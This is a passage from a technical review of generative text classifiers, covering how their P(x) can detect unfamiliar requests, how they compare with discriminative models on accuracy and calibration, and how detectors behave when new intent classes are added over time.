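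Ding and Gimpel improved the generative classifier by adding a hidden variable c with 10 or 30 possible values:

P(x | y) = Σ P(x | c, y) P(c), summed over all values of c.

The model learns the values of c without supervision. On AG News, some values corresponded to verb tense, place names or amounts of money, while the four labels were spread almost evenly across the values. Using c raised accuracy from 37.8% to 61.4% with 20 examples per class. A model that captures variation unrelated to the labels might also estimate P(x) better, but Ding and Gimpel did not test out-of-distribution detection.

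### Transformers of three sizes

In 2025, Kasa and colleagues compared five transformer designs on nine datasets. They trained each design with 1, 6 and 12 layers and on seven training set sizes, from 128 examples in total up to the full dataset. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for 2,835 runs. They measured performance by weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to the class's frequency.

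| Layers | Few labelled examples | Ample labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All designs close to guessing | Discriminative encoder best |
| 6 | Text diffusion best | Encoder ahead of text diffusion |
| 12 | Label-first model and text diffusion ahead of the encoder | Masked model best |

The usual crossover disappeared in the smallest models, where only the encoder kept improving with more data. It also changed at 12 layers, where the masked model overtook the encoder on full datasets. Kasa and colleagues suggest that predicting masked words acts as a form of pretraining on the same texts and helps the model generalise better.

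The most accurate design is often the masked model or text diffusion, which are poor choices for detection because neither gives an exact P(x). The label-first model does give an exact P(x), and its advantage came with few labels and 12 layers. The label-last model also gives an exact P(x). It generally did worse than the label-first model with few labels and varied more between runs, but did better with ample data.

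#### Calibration and noise

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the labels it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. On SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, the encoder was well calibrated at every training size, while the masked model needed ample data to be well calibrated. With few labels, the 12-layer label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last model on seven of the nine datasets. These results concern P(y|x) on familiar text. P(x) cancels out of the label probabilities, so good calibration is not evidence that P(x) is accurate.

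Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts by dropping random tokens or replacing them with others. The table shows the average share of tokens that had to be damaged before F1 fell by 10%, for 12-layer models trained on the full datasets.

| Design | Dropped tokens | Replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Label last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
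| Masked | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The label-first model tolerated less noise than the encoder, but this does not make it a worse detector, because noise tolerance and detection are different goals. Random replacement words usually lower a text's probability under every class, and the label changes only if they lower it much more under some classes than others. A text with a quarter of its words replaced might therefore still get the right label and have a P(x) low enough to flag it as unusual.

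#### What pretraining may change

Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch. This separates the effects of design and pretraining data, but engineers today usually start from a pretrained model. Pretraining could reduce the generative advantage, because a discriminative classifier would no longer have to learn the language from a few labelled texts. Ding and Gimpel report that pretrained word embeddings helped their discriminative classifiers more than their generative ones, though they give no figures. The earlier result from Talur and colleagues also suggests that pretraining could reduce this advantage, since a pretrained RoBERTa detected unfamiliar requests well after training on only five requests per intent.

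Pretraining may not remove the advantage entirely. The 2023 paper *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* extends the theory to more than two classes and tests it with pretrained image models. Naive Bayes converged faster in every setting, but the crossover between the two classifiers appeared only when the pretraining had used labels. Testing this on text would require generative and discriminative classifiers that start from similar pretrained models, a comparison Kasa and colleagues leave to future work.

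### Accuracy under shift

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* addresses a different weakness of discriminative training. A discriminative classifier may learn a shortcut, such as treating any mention of a particular group of people as a sign of a toxic comment. Once the shortcut gives the right label for most training texts, the classifier learns little more from those texts. A generative classifier continues to learn from them because it has to predict all their words.

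CivilComments was the study's only text dataset. The study measured each classifier's accuracy on familiar data and in the group of comments where that classifier did worst.

| Model and training objective | Familiar data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label given text | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Encoder, label given text, with balanced classes | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Left-to-right model, label given text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
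| Left-to-right model, text followed by label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Left-to-right model, text given label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The label-first model in the last row had the best worst-group accuracy, but its accuracy on familiar data was about 11 points lower than the standard encoder's. The three left-to-right models had the same architecture and size. The one trained on text followed by label learned P(x), but it did no better on the worst group than the one trained on labels alone. Robustness to the shortcut must therefore have come from modelling the text given the label.

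A simulation linked this robustness to sample efficiency. With 1,026 features, a linear generative classifier gave almost no weight to a misleading feature after 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression gave that feature substantial weight until it had thousands of examples. This advantage depended on the genuine feature being reliable. When that feature's standard deviation rose from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

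These results measure accuracy, not detection. The shift in CivilComments would be an awkward target for a detector because comments like those in the worst group did appear in training, only less often. If their rarity lowers P(x), a detector could send comments about a minority group to human review more often than other comments, even when the classifier labels them correctly.

### Why accurate labels do not guarantee a useful P(x)

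A classifier needs only the differences between the classes' log-likelihoods to choose a label, but a detector needs their overall level, which can take much more data to learn.

Suppose, for example, that a naive Bayes classifier has the same number of training requests for weather and for book ratings, and estimates word probabilities as (texts with the word + 1) / (texts + 2). "Leeds" occurs in one weather request in 1,000, and "coffee" occurs in no familiar request.

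| Weather requests in training | Probability of "Leeds" | Probability of "coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| 20, none with "Leeds" | 1/22 ≈ 0.045 | 1/22 ≈ 0.045 |
| 5,000, five with "Leeds" | 6/5,002 ≈ 0.0012 | 1/5,002 ≈ 0.0002 |

With 20 requests per class, neither "Leeds" nor "coffee" has occurred in either class. The model therefore gives both words the same probability in both classes, and they don't affect the choice of label. The classifier can already be accurate if it has learned words such as "rain" and "rate". But P(x) does not distinguish "Leeds", which belongs in familiar requests, from "coffee", which does not. With 5,000 requests, "Leeds" is six times as probable as "coffee" among weather requests. A neural model can do better with little data by using similarities between words, especially after pretraining, but it still has to learn which rare words belong in familiar text.

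*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* makes the general point with a mixture. Take an accurate generative classifier with equally frequent classes, and mix each P(x|y) with the same unrelated distribution:

P′(x | y) = λ P(x | y) + (1 − λ) P_other(x).

The second term is the same for every class, so it doesn't change the order of the classes or any label. However, the marginal likelihood becomes λP(x) + (1 − λ)P_other(x). Suppose P(x) is 10⁻⁹ for a familiar request and 10⁻¹² for an unfamiliar one, while P_other(x) is 10⁻¹³ for the familiar request and 10⁻⁸ for the unfamiliar one. With λ = 0.01, the mixture is about 10⁻¹¹ for the familiar request and 10⁻⁸ for the unfamiliar one. The classifier is as accurate as before, but its marginal likelihood is now wrongly higher for the unfamiliar request.

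Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme mixture. In the paper's experiments on images, accuracy rose as the generative model fitted held-out familiar data better. However, a better fit to familiar data does not always improve detection.

#### Unlabelled text

These studies measure sample efficiency in labelled examples, but a model can learn P(x) without labels, as GPT-2 did in the work of Arora and colleagues. A company with 200 labelled requests and 100,000 unlabelled ones could train a detector on all of them, whichever kind of classifier it uses to predict the labels. With that much unlabelled text, the 200 labels would probably add little to the estimate of P(x).

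Unlabelled logs contain some of the unfamiliar requests the detector is supposed to catch. Suppose 1% of logged requests are unfamiliar, and a certain request is 1,000 times as probable among them as among familiar requests. A model that fits the logs perfectly gives this request 0.99 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11 times its probability among familiar requests, which raises its log-probability by 2.4 nats. This would matter most for short requests with scores close to the threshold.

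Before launch, the labelled examples may be the only familiar text available. Labels could then make a real difference to P(x), but the small sample also makes the threshold unreliable. With seven intents and 20 requests for each, an engineer might train on 90 requests and hold out 50. If the threshold were set on those 50 for a 5% false alarm rate, that rate would have a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. A generative classifier that learns labels quickly does not reduce this error.

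### Studies that vary training size and measure detection

No published study appears to have trained generative text classifiers on different amounts of data and measured how well their P(x) detects unfamiliar text. Yogatama and colleagues varied the training size only in their accuracy tests, not in their test of P(x) on AG News.

The closest study of text is *Metric Learning and Adaptive Boundary for Out-of-Domain Detection* (2022), which trains a network to group similar requests and learns a boundary around each intent. On CLINC150, with a quarter of the intents treated as familiar, the method did well even with a small fraction of the training sentences. However, the experiment measured accuracy and F1 over all classes, so its results don't separate detection from choosing the right intent. The method also doesn't compute P(x).

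*Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) measured detection directly, but on images and without a generative classifier. As the number of training images per class increased, classification accuracy and AUROC rose gradually and FPR95 fell. With two images per class, methods that adapt only a small part of a pretrained network had an AUROC 16 to 18 points higher than full fine-tuning when both used the energy score. With all the training data, full fine-tuning was as good as two of the three methods and clearly better than the third. The best training method may therefore depend on how much labelled data is available.

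## Can the detector be updated when new classes appear?

If many users ask an assistant for coffee, the company may decide to add a coffee intent. From then on, the detector should treat such requests as familiar. A generative classifier allows this without retraining on the old data:

1. The detector flags requests with a low P(x).
2. People read the flagged requests and label those that share a new intent.
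3. An engineer fits P(x|y) for the new class, using only its own examples.
4. The program adds the new class to the label counts, which changes every P(y).
5. The program sums over all the classes, old and new, to get the new P(x).

Let π be the new class's share of the labelled examples. The updated marginal likelihood is

P_new(x) = (1 − π) P_old(x) + π P(x | new class).

The earlier classifier, which had two equally frequent intents, gave an unfamiliar eight-token request a log-probability of −40.7. Suppose the request was for coffee, the detector flags any request above 4 nats per token, and the training set has 1,000 requests per intent. If people then label 50 coffee requests, π is 50/2,050, or 2.4%.

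| | Familiar request | Coffee request |
|---|---|---|
| log P(x) before the update | −18.7 | −40.7 |
| Surprisal per token before | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| log P(x given coffee) | −45 | −20 |
| log P(x) after the update | −18.7 | −23.7 |
| Surprisal per token after | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The detector now accepts the coffee request, and the classifier labels it as coffee with near certainty. The log P(x) of the familiar request barely changes. Adding a class can lower log P(x) by at most −log(1 − π), which is 0.025 here, because the new term in the sum cannot be negative.

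### Why discriminative training forgets

Learning classes in sequence without retraining on the earlier data is a form of continual learning, and ordinary discriminative training does badly at it. If every training example is a coffee request, the network can minimize the loss, −log P(coffee|x), by predicting coffee for every input, without learning anything about coffee. Suppose an old weather request has logits of 8 for weather, 2 for book ratings and 0 for coffee. Raising the bias of the coffee class by 12 reduces the loss on the new examples but also gives the weather request a 98% probability of being about coffee. Losing earlier abilities in this way is called catastrophic forgetting.

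Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, explain the difference by which distributions recent data can bias. A batch that contains only coffee requests gives a badly biased estimate of P(y|x), but not of P(x|y) for coffee. It also biases P(y), but a running count of the labels corrects that.

Yogatama and colleagues tested this on text by presenting the classes of five datasets one at a time. The table gives the accuracy after the last class was presented. The final column is the accuracy of always predicting the same class, if all classes are equally common.

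| Dataset | Shared generative LSTM | Independent generative LSTMs | Discriminative LSTM | One class always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.2% | 90.7% | 40.5% | 25.0% |
| Yelp, two classes | 86.4% | 90.0% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Yelp, five classes | 51.4% | 52.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| DBpedia | 95.7% | 94.8% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Yahoo questions | 68.5% | 70.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The discriminative model forgot nearly everything on three of the datasets. Tuning the learning rate and freezing parts of the network did not prevent this, and results varied widely between runs with the same learning rate.

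### Two ways to add a class

With independent LSTMs, adding a class means training one new model on that class's texts and updating P(y). The old models never change, so the order of the classes makes no difference. On four of the five datasets, the accuracy was exactly the same as with ordinary training. (For five-class Yelp, the paper gives 52.7% here and 51.9% for ordinary training, without explaining the difference.)

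The shared LSTM is harder to update, because training its shared weights on coffee requests would also change P(x|y) for every other class. Yogatama and colleagues first trained the shared parts as a language model on unlabelled text, with a random vector in place of the label embedding and no class-specific biases. They then froze these parts and learned only a label embedding and a vector of word biases for each new class. Accuracy was at most 1.8 points lower than with ordinary training.

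The unlabelled text was the full training set with its labels removed, so the language model had already trained on texts from classes that were introduced later. This is a reasonable way to test forgetting, but it would weaken a test of detection, because the pretraining raises the probability that the model assigns to texts the detector should flag. An assistant's language model could not train in advance on requests for an intent that no one has thought of yet.

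Storage grows with each new class under either method. With the 100,000-word vocabulary of the earlier example, 150 intents would need about 15 million parameters in addition to the shared network, or more than 3 billion with separate networks. *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) notes that the existing generative classifiers it examined also avoid forgetting by growing with each class.

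### Gaussian classes on pretrained features

A pretrained network can replace the shared LSTM. Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, keep the network frozen and model the features of each class as a Gaussian, as the Mahalanobis distance does. To add a class, they compute its mean and update the covariance matrix that all classes share. Their full method, KLDA, first converts the 768 features of BART into 5,000 random cosine features, which makes the classes easier to separate.

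| Method | CLINC150 | Banking intents | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one group of classes after another | 42.1% | 31.8% | 43.5% |
| Best fine-tuning method designed to limit forgetting | 76.4% | 59.3% | 65.4% |
| Nearest class mean | 83.6% | 71.1% | 75.7% |
| Gaussian classes, original features | 93.7% | 89.1% | 93.4% |
| KLDA | 95.9% | 92.2% | 94.1% |
| Fine-tuning on all classes at once | 95.3% | 91.4% | 94.8% |

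KLDA nearly matched or exceeded joint fine-tuning on these datasets, and on CLINC150 it trained in about 10 seconds instead of four minutes. It stores about 29.5 million numbers, most of them in the covariance matrix, which does not grow with the number of classes, and each new class adds 5,000 more.

Momeni and colleagues describe each class's Gaussian as an out-of-distribution detector, but they measured only accuracy. They also drop P(x) from their classification formula as a constant, so a detector would have to include it.

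These results depend on keeping the features fixed. *Task-recency bias strikes back* (2024), a study of images, retrains the feature extractor for each group of classes. It finds that the features of old classes then no longer match their stored Gaussians, and it corrects the Gaussians by learning a mapping from the old features to the new.

### Replay

The usual alternative is replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones in training. Replay works with discriminative classifiers, but van de Ven and colleagues point out that privacy rules or limited storage may prevent a service from keeping old data, and that repeated retraining takes a lot of computation.

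*Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared replay with Gaussian classes on three image datasets. The Gaussian method stored no images and had an average accuracy of 87.9%. The best replay method stored 5,000 images and reached 85.8%, even though the researchers identified the new images for it, while the Gaussian method had to detect them.

With replay, an engineer can score the stored old requests again after every update and check whether the detector's threshold still gives the intended false alarm rate. A generative classifier does not need old text for training, but a small held-out sample would still be useful for this check.

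### Can the name of a class replace labelled examples?

Labelling takes time, so Yogatama and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognise a class from its name alone. They fixed each label embedding to a pretrained word vector, such as the one for "sports", and removed all texts of one class from the training data. The discriminative LSTM never predicted the removed class, while the generative LSTM predicted it with high precision but identified only about 1% of that class's texts.

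Self-training improved these results. The model labelled the development set, then retrained on its original training data plus the texts it had assigned to the hidden class. On AG News, it then found 83% of the sports items with 96% precision, and 54% of the science and technology items with 92% precision. Other classes remained difficult. On DBpedia, the model found none of the office holders, although it found 90% of the athletes. On Yahoo, it found more than a fifth of the hidden class only when that class was sports.

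Hiding two AG News classes at once lowered overall accuracy from 83–88% to 61–68%. In each of the six pairs, the model found less than 7% of the texts in one of the hidden classes. Precision also fell, so self-training added many wrongly labelled texts. Human labels are hard to avoid, because an assistant may well receive several new intents in the same month, and someone must understand a new intent before naming it.

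### What the theory says about detection

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, connect learning in sequence with detection. A task in their theory is a group of classes learned together, and no two tasks overlap. The probability of class j in task k then splits into two factors:

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | x, task k) × P(task k | x).

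They prove that the second factor is accurate if each task has a good detector. The proof divides each detector's probability by the sum over all tasks. Suppose every detector gives a probability of 0.99 to text from its own task and 0.01 to text from any other. With 10 tasks, the correct task gets 0.99 / (0.99 + 9 × 0.01), or 0.92. With 100 tasks, it gets only 0.50, because small detection errors add up as the number of tasks grows.

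They also prove the converse, that an accurate classifier implies a good detector for every task. The detectors in that proof are the classifier's own task probabilities. Like label probabilities, these contain no P(x), and they add up to one over the known tasks even for a request unlike any of them. The high accuracies above therefore don't guarantee good detection of such requests.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, call this closed-world detection, because it only has to separate each learned task from the other learned tasks. They extend the theory to the open world by requiring detectors to also reject inputs from classes the model has not learned. The theory states what an updated classifier needs, but an experiment is needed to show whether P(x) provides it.

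### Measured detection after updates

Most experiments on adding classes to a detector use images. In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined 15 detectors, all built on discriminative classifiers, with four methods of learning classes in sequence. AUROC fell as the number of classes grew. The classifiers became less confident about images from old classes, which made those images look unfamiliar, and they confidently assigned unfamiliar images to the newest classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.75, depending on the learning method.

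Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, tested detection before each update, using the next group of classes as the unfamiliar data. They also found more false alarms for older classes. On bird photographs learned in 20 steps, assigning each image to the nearest class mean was more accurate than using an ordinary linear layer (81.4% against 61.7%) but had a lower AUROC (0.763 against 0.796). Better retention of old classes does not guarantee better detection, although these tests used MSP as the default score, not a density.

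Kaymak and colleagues used a density score to flag images far from every known class. Their system then obtained the true label of each flagged image, updated the mean of its class and continued. It treated a new class as familiar after 30 labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, the F-score for detection was 79.7%, compared with 74.5% when the system ignored the partly learned classes. This suggests that even a rough model of a new class helps the system recognise more members of that class. The F-score covers the whole stream of images, so it cannot be used to tell whether detection improved or worsened as classes accumulated.

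*Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (Pisante and Formentin, 2026) describes the closest experiment on text. The system starts with 50 known intents and then receives two batches of new ones. It flags a request only if the classifier's confidence is low, the uncertainty of the request's feature vector is high, and the density of that vector is low. After each batch, it retrains with up to 5,000 stored requests, refits the density and recalculates its thresholds.

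Over five runs, 84% to 88% of the flagged requests were new, but the system found only 51% to 57% of the new requests. The F1 score for new requests levelled off over the later phases, which is encouraging. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of the density score from that of the other two signals, or the effect of the updates from that of replay. No published study appears to have measured the P(x) of a generative text classifier before and after each new class is added.

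### Why a fixed threshold drifts

If the old class models stay fixed, adding classes has little effect on false alarms for old requests. Log P(x) for an old request falls by at most −log s, where s is the original classes' share of the labelled examples. If new intents make up half of the examples, the drop is at most 0.69 nats, or less than 0.09 per token for an eight-token request.

The new class is more likely to cause false alarms. A model trained on 50 coffee requests may give another coffee request a log-probability of −32 instead of −20. After the update, log P(x) is −35.7, or 4.5 nats per token, so the detector flags a kind of request that people have already labelled. The 50 examples are also a biased sample, because people saw only the coffee requests that the detector had flagged.

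Missed detections can increase too, since each new class model might assign a high probability to unfamiliar text. If each class model wrongly accepted a different 0.1% of unfamiliar requests, 150 classes would together accept 15% of them. An engineer who sets the threshold using only familiar requests would not notice this increase.

Gaussian classes also drift if they share a covariance that changes with each update, as in KLDA and in *TAP* (2026), a similar method for images. If a feature has a variance of 1 in the old classes and 4 in an equally large new class, the shared variance rises to 2.5. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a text three units from the nearest mean then falls from 9 to 3.6, so a threshold of 4 would now accept the text. Kaymak and colleagues avoid this by keeping the covariance from the initial classes. They also tried a separate covariance for each new class, but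 accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 85.3% to 82.9%, probably because each new class had too few examples.

### Are separately trained models comparable?

The classifier uses Bayes' rule to compare the outputs of all the class models directly, so the models must assign probabilities on the same scale. Suppose an engineer gives the coffee model a vocabulary of only 500 words and replaces every other word with a single "unknown" symbol. If the model gives that symbol a probability of 0.2, its negative log-probability for a rare book title is 1.6 nats per word instead of 9, and the classifier may label book ratings as coffee requests. The detector would also accept eight words of nonsense, because they would average about 2.1 nats each, including the penalty for the coffee class's low frequency, which is below the threshold of 4.

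Using the same vocabulary and tokeniser for every class prevents this failure. Sharing a frozen language model should also help, because the class models then differ only in the parts trained on each class's data. The amount of training data would still differ between classes.

### Wrong labels

The cycle also depends on people labelling flagged requests correctly. Suppose a reviewer mistakes 50 spam messages for a new intent. The next update raises P(x) for similar spam, so the detector stops flagging it, and reviewers no longer see the messages that would reveal the mistake. A spammer could try to cause this by sending many variants of one message. Kim and colleagues (2023) warn that detection errors carry over into later learning and that checking them generally requires people.

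Automatic labelling increases the risk. Pisante and Formentin's system groups flagged requests into clusters and turns the most reliable clusters into new intents. In the best clusters, 91% to 97% of the requests shared a true intent, but in the more mixed ones only 19% to 60% did. Overall, the clusters had almost no agreement with the true intents. *OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) also clusters rejected texts, then names each cluster by extracting keywords, a method that can name a cluster of spam as easily as a real intent.

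Adding a bad class is easy to undo when each class has its own model. Deleting the class and its label count restores the previous P(x) exactly, if nothing else in the model has changed. If the classes share a covariance, the engineer must also subtract what the bad class added to it. The engineer can't subtract a class from a network retrained with replay, and would have to return to a saved copy and repeat every later update.
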